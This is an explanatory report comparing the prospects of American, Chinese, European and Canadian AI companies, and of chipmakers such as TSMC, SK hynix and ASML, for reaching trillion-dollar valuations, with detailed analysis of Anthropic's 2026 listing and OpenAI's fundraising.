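# Whether AI companies outside the United States can become trillion-dollar firms: American, Chinese, European and Canadian prospects compared

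## What a trillion-dollar valuation means and what it requires

A trillion-dollar company is one whose shares are together worth at least $1,000 billion. Very few companies have reached that size, and most are American. In 2026 investors began to value the leading American artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories at about a trillion dollars. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November at a valuation well above that. That year the leading developers in China, Europe and Canada were worth tens of billions.

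Fortune (2026) compared company values with countries' yearly output and placed Berkshire Hathaway, an American investment group then worth $1.03 trillion, between the Netherlands and Switzerland. The comparison gives little more than an order of magnitude, because a company's value is a stock of wealth while a country's output is a yearly flow.

### Market prices and private prices

Market capitalisation is a listed company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. The share price is public, but the number of shares can be disputed. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, when the shares closed at $97.17. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) used the same closing price. The higher figure implies about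 18 billion shares and the lower about 13.4 billion, probably because one count includes shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. Both figures exceed a trillion dollars, but the $450 billion gap between them is nearly as large as the average value of the world's hundred most valuable companies, which was $518 billion on 31 March 2026 according to the accounting firm PwC.

An unlisted company has no daily share price, so its valuation comes from the last sale of its shares. If an investor pays $2 billion for new shares that make up 2% of the company, its "post-money" valuation is $100 billion, including the $2 billion just invested. That figure applies the price of the new shares to the whole company, which nobody has offered to buy for $100 billion.

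This is weaker evidence than a market price. Investors who think the price is too high stay away and have no easy way to bet against it, so the figure reflects the views of the most eager buyers. The new shares often carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company is later sold cheaply, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares overstates what the ordinary shares are worth. Sometimes the buyer also sells the company chips or cloud services and expects to get part of the money back as orders. The figure also doesn't change until the next sale, even if conditions do.

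A stock exchange listing reduces these problems but does not remove them. In its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares on an exchange, Anthropic sold 980 million shares, roughly one in eighteen on the higher share count. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, which raised the valuation to $2.01 trillion, but it had fallen by about $250 billion by the close.

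PetroChina, the Chinese state oil company, passed $1 trillion in value on its first day of trading in Shanghai in November 2007, though Marketplace names Apple, which reached that value in 2018, as the first company to do so. PetroChina's figure applied the Shanghai price to all of its shares, but only a small fraction traded there, and investors in Hong Kong were buying others for much less.

### The arithmetic of a trillion dollars

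The usual measure for a young company is the revenue multiple, which is its value divided by its annual revenue or its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve). At 20 times revenue, a company needs $50 billion of revenue a year to be worth a trillion dollars, and at 35 times it needs about $29 billion.

Most large companies trade at far lower multiples of revenue. Amazon and Walmart each sold a little over $700 billion of goods and services in their latest financial years. Fortune put Amazon's market value at $2.24 trillion, about three times its revenue, and Walmart's at roughly $913 billion, about 1.3 times. Shareholders are ultimately paying for profit, and Amazon's was about three and a half times Walmart's.

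The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's value divided by its annual profit. In *The Era of the Trillion Dollar*, Pillai gave the example of the chip designer Nvidia, which in June 2026 had profits of around $160 billion and a value 32 times as large, or about $5.1 trillion. At that ratio, a company needs about $31 billion in annual profit to be worth a trillion dollars, and at a ratio of 20 it needs $50 billion.

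The two yardsticks are connected:

revenue multiple = profit margin × price-to-earnings ratio

A company with a 25% profit margin that trades at 32 times its profit, as Nvidia did, is worth 8 times its revenue, so it needs $125 billion of sales to be worth a trillion dollars. An investor who pays 20 times revenue for a company with $50 billion of sales is also valuing it at a trillion dollars, but its sales would have to grow two and a half times at that margin for the same price to equal 32 times profit. At 35 times revenue, sales would have to grow more than fourfold. Pillai, who pointed out that the rocket company SpaceX was heading for a $1.77 trillion listing without a profit, called a trillion-dollar valuation "a massive expectation of the future".

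### Who is worth a trillion dollars

On 19 November 2026 Marketplace counted eleven trillion-dollar companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, plus SpaceX and Anthropic, which had not yet entered it. Marketplace named only the largest of the eleven, but the others can be identified by elimination. Thirteen companies in the index have ever passed a trillion dollars, and two of those, the chipmakers Micron and AMD, had almost certainly fallen back below it by then. Outside the United States, two companies were still clearly above a trillion dollars in early December, which brings the total to fifteen.

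| Kind of business | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software, devices and internet platforms | Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | none |
| Chips | Nvidia, Broadcom | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| AI model development | Anthropic | none |
| Cars and rockets | Tesla, SpaceX | none |
| Retail, finance and medicines | Walmart, Berkshire Hathaway, Eli Lilly | none |
| Oil | none | Saudi Aramco (Saudi Arabia) |
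| Total | 13 | 2 |

The Saudi state holds nearly all of Saudi Aramco's stock, and some rankings leave the company out because so few shares trade.

The list of trillion-dollar companies was longer in the summer. On 22 June, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix overtook Samsung Electronics as the most valuable company in Seoul (Jun, 2026, *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*). *Samsung just lost a crown it held for 25 years* (Gangwar, 2026), citing Reuters, valued SK hynix at about $1.35 trillion and Samsung at about $1.34 trillion, excluding Samsung's preferred shares. *AMD beats Intel to the trillion-dollar club as stock price soars* (Roach, 2026) still listed SK hynix above a trillion dollars on 21 September.

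By 3 December the index had fallen nearly 40% from its June level. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*, gave closing prices of 1,337,000 won for SK hynix and 201,000 won for Samsung, with the dollar at 1,321.3 won. SK hynix has roughly 730 million shares, or slightly more after it sold new stock in July, so at that price it was worth about $750 billion. Samsung's roughly 5.9 billion ordinary shares were worth about $900 billion, and its preferred shares would bring the total closer to $1 trillion. The fall would have been steeper in dollars if the won had not strengthened from about 1,540 to the dollar, the rate implied by Reuters' June conversion. At December's rate, SK hynix's June value would have been nearly $1.6 trillion.

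The American chipmakers had a similar autumn. On 21 September, AMD became the fourth of them to pass a trillion dollars, according to Ruberry (2026), in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*. Less than four weeks later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Micron Is Down 30% From Its High* that Micron had fallen back below that mark. On 1 December, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares had not fallen that much two months in a row since 2008. In a market this volatile, a valuation is nearly useless without a date, because a company that "reached a trillion dollars" may have stayed there for only weeks.

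Only twenty companies have ever reached a trillion-dollar valuation, including those that later fell below it. Seven of them first did so in 2026. Fifteen are American. The other five are the oil companies PetroChina and Saudi Aramco and the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. None of the twenty is European or Canadian.

Europe's absence is part of a longer decline. The accounting firm EY (2026) found 16 European companies among the world's hundred most valuable at the end of June 2026, down from 46 in 2007. The number of American companies rose from 32 in 2007 to 60 at the end of 2025, according to EY's January count (EY, 2026). India's most valuable company, Reliance, was worth around $200 billion in June and, as Pillai noted, would have to grow fivefold to reach $1 trillion.

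### Three kinds of AI company

The phrase "AI company" covers three kinds of business, and the prospects of each are different.

A model developer trains general AI models and sells access to them as its main business. Anthropic and OpenAI are the largest, and others include DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Almost all of such a company's value depends on what its models may earn in future, so its valuation is the most direct measure of what investors think those models are worth.

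A platform company has a large internet or cloud business and also trains AI models. Examples are Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. These companies already earn most of their money from advertising, shopping and games. A platform company could therefore reach a trillion-dollar valuation with mediocre models if its older business did well enough.

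A chip supplier makes the processors and memory that AI runs on, or the machines that make them. Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix are chip suppliers, and so is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. These companies earn money whichever AI developer succeeds, as long as somebody keeps buying chips.

If chip suppliers count as AI companies, companies outside the United States have already reached trillion-dollar valuations, but no non-American platform company or model developer has done so.

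### What counts as outside the United States

A company can be foreign by its headquarters, its ownership or the exchange where its shares trade, and these are often in different countries. SK hynix is based in South Korea and listed in Seoul, but since July 2026 its shares have also traded in New York, where it raised $26.5 billion. The chip designer Arm is based in Britain, majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank and listed on Nasdaq. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, so any value it creates adds to the valuation of an American company.

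PwC assigns a company to the place where it has its headquarters. This is also the best single test for AI companies, because the location of the headquarters usually determines which government has the most power over the management and where the senior researchers work. By this test SK hynix is Korean and Arm is British, wherever their shares trade. Ownership matters for who grows rich, and DeepMind, as a subsidiary, has no share price of its own. The place of listing matters mostly for raising money, and a company can stay in Paris or Toronto and still sell shares to American investors.

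### Money before sales

Where a company of this size can grow depends largely on capital, compute, talent and government policy. Capital is money from investors, lenders or a parent company. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Talent means the fairly small number of people who know how to train the strongest models. Government policy affects the other three through subsidies, public contracts, immigration rules and export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to certain countries.

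A developer needs capital first because it must pay to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, before that model earns anything. The training costs for chips, electricity and researchers are much the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million end up using the model. Rivals may release something better within months, so the developer has to start paying for the next model while the current one is still earning back its cost. A company that could spend only what it had already earned would fall behind from the start.

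An AI company can raise far more from investors than it earns in sales, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that came from a one-off charge. The IPO then raised about $81 billion, five times the company's revenue for the first half of the year.

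A high valuation also lets a company raise money while giving up less ownership. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5% of itself. A developer worth $20 billion would have to give new investors about 71% of the enlarged company to raise the same amount, and few founders would agree to that, even if they could find the investors. Platform companies can avoid this by paying for training out of the profits of their older businesses. A state can also provide money, as an investor or as a customer.

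Smaller developers can reuse published methods or train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique known as distillation, and end up a few months behind the leaders at a fraction of the cost. That may be enough to run a sound business. But to be worth a trillion dollars at the multiples worked out above, such a company would still need $29 billion to $50 billion in yearly sales while at least one competitor offers a better product.

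## Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only model developers that investors have valued at at least a trillion dollars. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Former OpenAI researchers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

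### Anthropic's path to the stock exchange

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, led the round, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion by March 2025 and at three times that six months later.

The table below compares each later valuation, mostly from Sacra, with the latest annualised revenue known at the time. The revenue figures come from Sacra, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and Duprey's *Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO Is Nov. 19* (2026).

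| Date | Valuation | New money for Anthropic | Lead investors | Annualised revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $13 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | $4 billion (July 2025) | 46 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | $9 billion (end of 2025) | 42 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $47 billion (May) | 21 |
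| July 2026 | $1.2 trillion | none (private resales) | none | $65 billion (July) | 18 |
| November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion | stock market buyers and seven suppliers | $81 billion (October) | 19 |

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold and its annualised revenue about twentyfold, so investors were paying much less for each dollar of sales by the end. The first two multiples are somewhat too high, because revenue had already grown by the time the rounds closed. Because the company is growing so fast, the multiple also depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. February's valuation was 42 times annualised revenue but 83 times the $4.6 billion that Anthropic reported for all of 2025, which helps explain why IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* put some early rounds above 90 times revenue.

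The July figure is the least reliable in the table. It comes from the secondary market, where employees and early investors sell existing shares privately and the company receives nothing. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that brokers could find almost nobody willing to sell. A few eager buyers therefore set the price. Four months later, however, investors paid more on the stock market.

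Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The top of that range matched the $1.4 trillion valuation that newspapers expected. A day later the company sold 980 million shares at $83. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, and Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Some investors had hoped for more than the resulting $1.5 trillion valuation, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) compared with an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

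*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of its first week of trading at $1.6 trillion. By 8 December the shares had risen 20% from their first close, to about $117. *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) gives a value near $905 billion for that day, which is almost certainly too low because it implies only 7.8 billion shares. At the $83 offer price, that many shares would have valued Anthropic at about $640 billion, a third below the valuation investors paid in May, and nobody reported such a fall. The two share counts behind the first-day figures give values of $1.6 trillion and $2.1 trillion for 8 December.

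### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which took the 2026 third-quarter figure from the amended prospectus.

Anthropic recorded a net loss of $104 billion on sales of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but most of the loss was an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the right to exchange, and the company must record that increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to such revaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing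 the original prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

The operating result, which leaves out such revaluations, is more useful. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. A developer with too little capital to commit to years of payments has to rent most of its compute this way, so it pays more per unit and buys less.

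Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it has hardly needed its investors' money to cover losses. Much of that money's value is that it makes Anthropic a credible buyer, because cloud companies and data-centre builders will only reserve capacity for customers that look able to pay for it over many years. By early November Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

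### OpenAI's autumn fundraising

OpenAI is still a private company. In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Its revenue was then about $2 billion a month, so the valuation was about 35 times annualized revenue. In July its shares traded at prices that implied a valuation of $908 billion. OpenAI had filed for its own stock market listing on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026), a data company that follows private investment.

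In October OpenAI tried to raise more money before Anthropic's listing, since both companies were seeking investment from many of the same institutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Racing To Raise $30 Billion Before Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reported a target of about $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, with SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX in talks to take part. Within a week OpenAI had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue were leading the round, and described the money as a bridge to a listing.

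OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The round was still open at the start of December, and *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had extended it. The valuation is therefore based on the sale of little more than 1% of the company, after buyers had resisted a higher price. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in November, and public trading has tested its price every day since.

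OpenAI's losses probably explain some of the hesitation. Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $1.03 in the same quarter, or less than a dollar excluding share-based pay and donations.

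### Whether sales through partners count in full

In September 2026, newspapers widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) later explained that someone had adjusted the figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. By OpenAI's usual method, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, and it was still about that at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Fortune. OpenAI responded that its revenue was growing rapidly.

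Both companies sell their models through cloud companies as well as directly. Suppose a bank buys $100 of AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes on $80. The developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting. Its profit is the same either way, but gross accounting makes the developer look larger and its profit margin look thinner.

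Futurum Group argued that Anthropic's gross method inflates its headline revenue compared with that of companies that report net. The objection is fair for comparisons, but companies can't freely choose their method. Under American accounting rules, a seller that controls the service before the customer receives it records the full price, while one that only arranges the sale records its share. Two developers with different contracts can therefore apply the same rule correctly and report revenue that can't be compared.

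At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was worth 25 times its net revenue but about 18 times its adjusted gross revenue of $70 billion. Anthropic's listing price valued it at about 19 times its gross revenue. Investors therefore paid nearly the same for a dollar of gross revenue at both companies, and much of OpenAI's apparent premium came from the difference in accounting.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

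Google owns shares in Anthropic. It also rents cloud capacity to Anthropic under a commitment that had reached $121.3 billion by November, and Anthropic leases Google's chips under a separate agreement through Broadcom. Google's cloud business sells Anthropic's Claude models to its customers, and Google's Gemini models compete with Claude.

Other suppliers have made similar investments. Amazon, which sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its cloud service Bedrock, put in $5 billion of the $15 billion that cloud companies contributed to Anthropic's May round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion block in November. In February, OpenAI announced most of its $122 billion round, including pledges of $50 billion from Amazon, some of it conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia.

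An AI developer that raises money from its chip and cloud suppliers gets investors who understand what they are buying and, often, a place in the queue for scarce chips. It also reaches the suppliers' customers, who in Anthropic's case can add Claude to their existing cloud contracts. Anthropic gave up little control in exchange, because the suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote.

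The supplier gains a large customer and a share in that customer's success. That stake can become very valuable on paper. For example, AllMind found $50.5 billion of upward adjustments in Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026.

Critics call this financing circular because some of the money returns to the investor. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends $10 billion on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales that it funded. Its shareholders may take those sales as proof of demand for AI and push up its share price, which makes the next investment easier. The developer then raises its next round at a higher valuation, and the cloud company reports a gain on its stake. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers similarly lent customers the money to buy their equipment, and companies such as Lucent lost billions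 when those customers failed.

The loop does produce servers, which the developer uses to serve paying customers. The criticism is strongest when those customers pay much less than the servers cost. It also depends on how much of the developer's money comes from suppliers. Suppliers provided about $41 billion, or 22%, of the $184.5 billion that investors paid in Anthropic's May round and November listing. That $41 billion would cover less than a twentieth of Anthropic's compute contracts. By contrast, pledges from Amazon and Nvidia made up about two-thirds of OpenAI's March round. OpenAI also loses far more on its operations, so its spending on compute depends much more on its suppliers continuing to invest.

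The 24/7 Wall St. article of 12 November noted that the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, was already examining large technology companies' AI deals. If the commission restricted those deals, OpenAI would have more to lose than Anthropic.

### American conditions that helped

Anthropic and OpenAI drew capital from foreign as well as American investors. GIC and Temasek of Singapore, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and SoftBank all invested in one or both companies or discussed doing so. Foreign investors had money available for AI and chose American developers. Any explanation of why Europe and Canada have no equivalent company has to account for that choice as well as for the size of local funds.

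The public market was also very deep. Anthropic raised its target during the sale and still sold everything. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for private individuals. Only SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in June, has come close. The next largest offerings were SK hynix's in New York and Saudi Aramco's, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The block that Anthropic sold to seven suppliers was larger than Saudi Aramco's whole offering.

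American cloud companies had the cash to build data centres before demand arrived. Duprey reports that Amazon's capital expenditure was $77 billion in a single quarter, with about $220 billion planned for 2026. Anthropic could rent from several of them at once, and they bid against each other for its business.

People and money from older technology companies also helped. Anthropic's founders learned to train large models at OpenAI, which had hired many of its first researchers from Google. Anthropic's early backers included Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The cycle is now repeating on a larger scale. Dina put the Anthropic stakes of the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed at $25 billion each after the listing. Much of that money will go back to the firms' investors, who can put it into new companies.

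More than 11,900 business customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to the end of September, and together they accounted for 74% of its sales. Consulting firms spread the product further, and Deloitte alone made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Most of the revenue comes from usage fees, so a customer that lets Claude do longer tasks pays more without adding staff accounts. American companies buy more software than those of any other country, and they bought AI early. Duprey cites estimates that six leading Chinese AI companies together had annualised revenue of about $11 billion, against $105 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI.

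Federal policy mostly made investment in computing cheaper. A July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of chips and servers in the year they start using them, rather than over several years. Securities regulators also let companies submit a draft prospectus confidentially. Anthropic did so on 1 June, almost five months before it had to publish its accounts, where competitors could see them.

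### Policies that pulled the other way

In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label threatened Anthropic's government sales and could have driven away military contractors, and the company challenged it in court. Its annualised revenue still rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. A developer that depended on a single government for its sales, as some "sovereign AI" companies do, would have found such a dispute much harder to survive.

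Immigration policy is a slower problem. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A trillion-dollar company can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but a ten-person start-up that could become the next Anthropic may not be able to.

### Is it a bubble?

Anthropic listed amid fears of a bubble, in which buyers pay more than likely future profits justify because they expect to resell at a higher price. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) mentions these fears in its first lines, and a strategist Dina quoted called the sale the largest in history and said it came "late in the A.I. cycle".

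The case for a bubble starts with Anthropic's fixed bills, which it must pay even if demand stalls. About $447.5 billion of its $895 billion in commitments falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. Cirrone and Chu (2026) point out in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the money from the IPO covers about one year of compute and that far larger payments, which Anthropic can't cancel, come later. After September 2027, the remaining payments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year, or 1.4 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

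Sceptics also doubt the quality of the profits. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in a quarter when SpaceX, which rents it a large data centre, charged a reduced rate for May and June. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* gives the full rate as $1.25 billion a month. The discount could have been worth more than the profit, though SpaceX gave it while Anthropic was still moving onto the machines and couldn't yet use all of them.

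Companies also often switch between Claude and OpenAI's models when a new release does better on their tasks. This is a risk for Anthropic because five buyers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Competition is pushing prices down too. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

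The argument against a bubble rests on Anthropic's growth. Google's revenue rose 7% from one quarter to the next shortly before it went public in 2004, and Facebook's fell 6% in the first quarter of 2012, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's rose 47% in the quarter before its listing and 144% in the quarter before that. The ratio of its valuation to its revenue also fell by more than half while its valuation rose, whereas in a typical bubble prices rise faster than sales. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

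Growth is slowing, however. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was at least 14 times that of a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was about 12 times. Annualised revenue rose about 23% between July and October. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to stronger rivals and to models that customers liked less, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

PitchBook calculated in June that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. At the same ratio, the listing price of $1.5 trillion would require $540 billion to $700 billion. The upper figure is close to Walmart's annual sales. These requirements are demanding because they include a healthy return for investors who wait until 2030.

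An easier test is how soon revenue could make today's valuations look normal. At 8 times revenue, the multiple that Nvidia's profits supported in June, Anthropic would need sales of about $190 billion to be worth $1.5 trillion. If its revenue kept growing 23% every three months, it would reach that level about a year after October 2026, or in about two years at half that rate. Sales of that size would also cover its $116 billion a year in compute bills with roughly the same margin as in the third quarter. By the same test, OpenAI would need about $156 billion in sales to justify $1.25 trillion. That is three times its net revenue in November, which had barely changed in two months. OpenAI would also be starting from a much deeper loss.

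Some investors are betting on more than the sales trend. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, and Mowshowitz read the core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If that works, the leading laboratories could pull away from everyone else, and a high price today would be reasonable. If it doesn't, cheaper rivals a few months behind could take much of the business. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quoted one observer who attributed the first day's swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would become.

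## The chip makers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and their supplier ASML

Much of the money that Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute ends up with four companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics make most of the memory, and ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only ASML has never been worth a trillion dollars, though it has come within about $300 billion.

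The third-quarter profits in the table come from the Chinese article *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record* (Zheng, 2026) and the Korean article *Chips Make Up 42.7% of Exports* (Kwon, 2026). The figures for TSMC and ASML are net profits, after tax, while those for Samsung and SK hynix are operating profits, before interest and tax.

| Company | Main product for AI | Share of its market in 2025 | Value in relation to $1 trillion | Latest profit |
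|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Processors made to other companies' designs | about 70% of contract chipmaking | above it since 2025 | $23.9 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Samsung | Memory | about a third of working memory | passed it in the first half of 2026; about $900 billion on 3 December, without preferred shares | $80 billion, chips only (third quarter of 2026) |
| SK hynix | High-bandwidth memory | more than half of high-bandwidth memory | passed it in May 2026; about $750 billion on 3 December | $62.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
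| ASML | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | all of them | never reached it; about $690 billion in mid-October | €9.6 billion (2025) |

### Processors, memory and the machines that print them

Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google design advanced chips but own no factories that can make them. They send their designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, cuts the wafers into chips and packages them. Each manufacturing generation is labelled with a size in nanometres, such as 3 or 2, though the number is now mostly a brand name. Chips from a newer generation do more calculations for the same electricity. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and smartphones brought in 21%. According to Zheng, TSMC's chairman C. C. Wei said that nearly every AI company works with TSMC and that TSMC still can't make enough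 chips to meet demand.

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data, so it spends much of its time waiting. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. It consists of eight, twelve or more thin memory chips, stacked and connected by thousands of vertical wires, and sits beside the processor in the same package. SK hynix dominates this market, and in June 2026 it began sending customers samples of a twelve-layer stack that is over 20% more power-efficient than the previous generation, according to IANS's *SK hynix beats Samsung Electronics in market cap for 1st time* (2026).

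Samsung is a much broader company that sells phones, televisions and home appliances, makes ordinary memory as well as HBM, and competes with TSMC in contract chipmaking, where it has about 7% of the market. It was slow to get its HBM approved for Nvidia's best processors, which helps explain how the smaller SK hynix overtook it in market value.

All three chipmakers depend on ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia hits its first record since May, within $300B of $6T*). Lithography machines print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, and finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. Inside ASML's machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot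 vapour gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Each machine costs roughly €200 million or more.

### Four companies, very different prices

TSMC has the most secure claim to a trillion-dollar valuation. Its New York shares first implied that value in 2024, and its Taipei shares, which trade at a lower price, did so in July 2025. Its third-quarter net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total about $95 billion, so a trillion-dollar valuation would be only about ten and a half times annual profit.

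Samsung passed a trillion dollars in market value earlier in 2026 than SK hynix, which did so in late May, according to Pillai. By 22 June, SK hynix's shares had risen more than 340% since the start of the year, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea’s most valuable company* (2026). By early December, SK hynix had fallen 54% from its peak and Samsung 45%, according to an analyst quoted by Lee.

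Their share prices fell, but their profits didn't. SK hynix kept almost 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. At that quarter's pace, it would make $250 billion in operating profit a year, and on 3 December investors valued the company at only about three times that. Samsung's market value was a similar multiple of its chip business's profit. Multiples this low imply that investors expect profits to collapse.

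In early June ASML was worth $674 billion, breaking the European record of $650 billion that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk set in 2024 (James, 2026, *ASML becomes Europe's most valuable company ever*). By 20 July it was worth about $700 billion, and analysts considered a trillion a matter of time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*). Constantin's article of 2 October still put the gap to a trillion at $300 billion, but it used the July value.

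The estimate for mid-October is similar. On 14 October, when ASML published its third-quarter results, *ASML-Aktie +3%* (2026) gave the company's value as 600 billion, evidently in euros, or about $690 billion at $1.15 to the euro. ASML is probably further from a trillion dollars now, given the autumn slump in chip shares. On 2 December, Schröder (2026) reported in *ASML-Aktie* that the shares were falling on fears about exports, although demand remained strong. If they had fallen 20% since mid-October, the company would be worth about $550 billion, and its value would have to rise by some 80% to reach a trillion.

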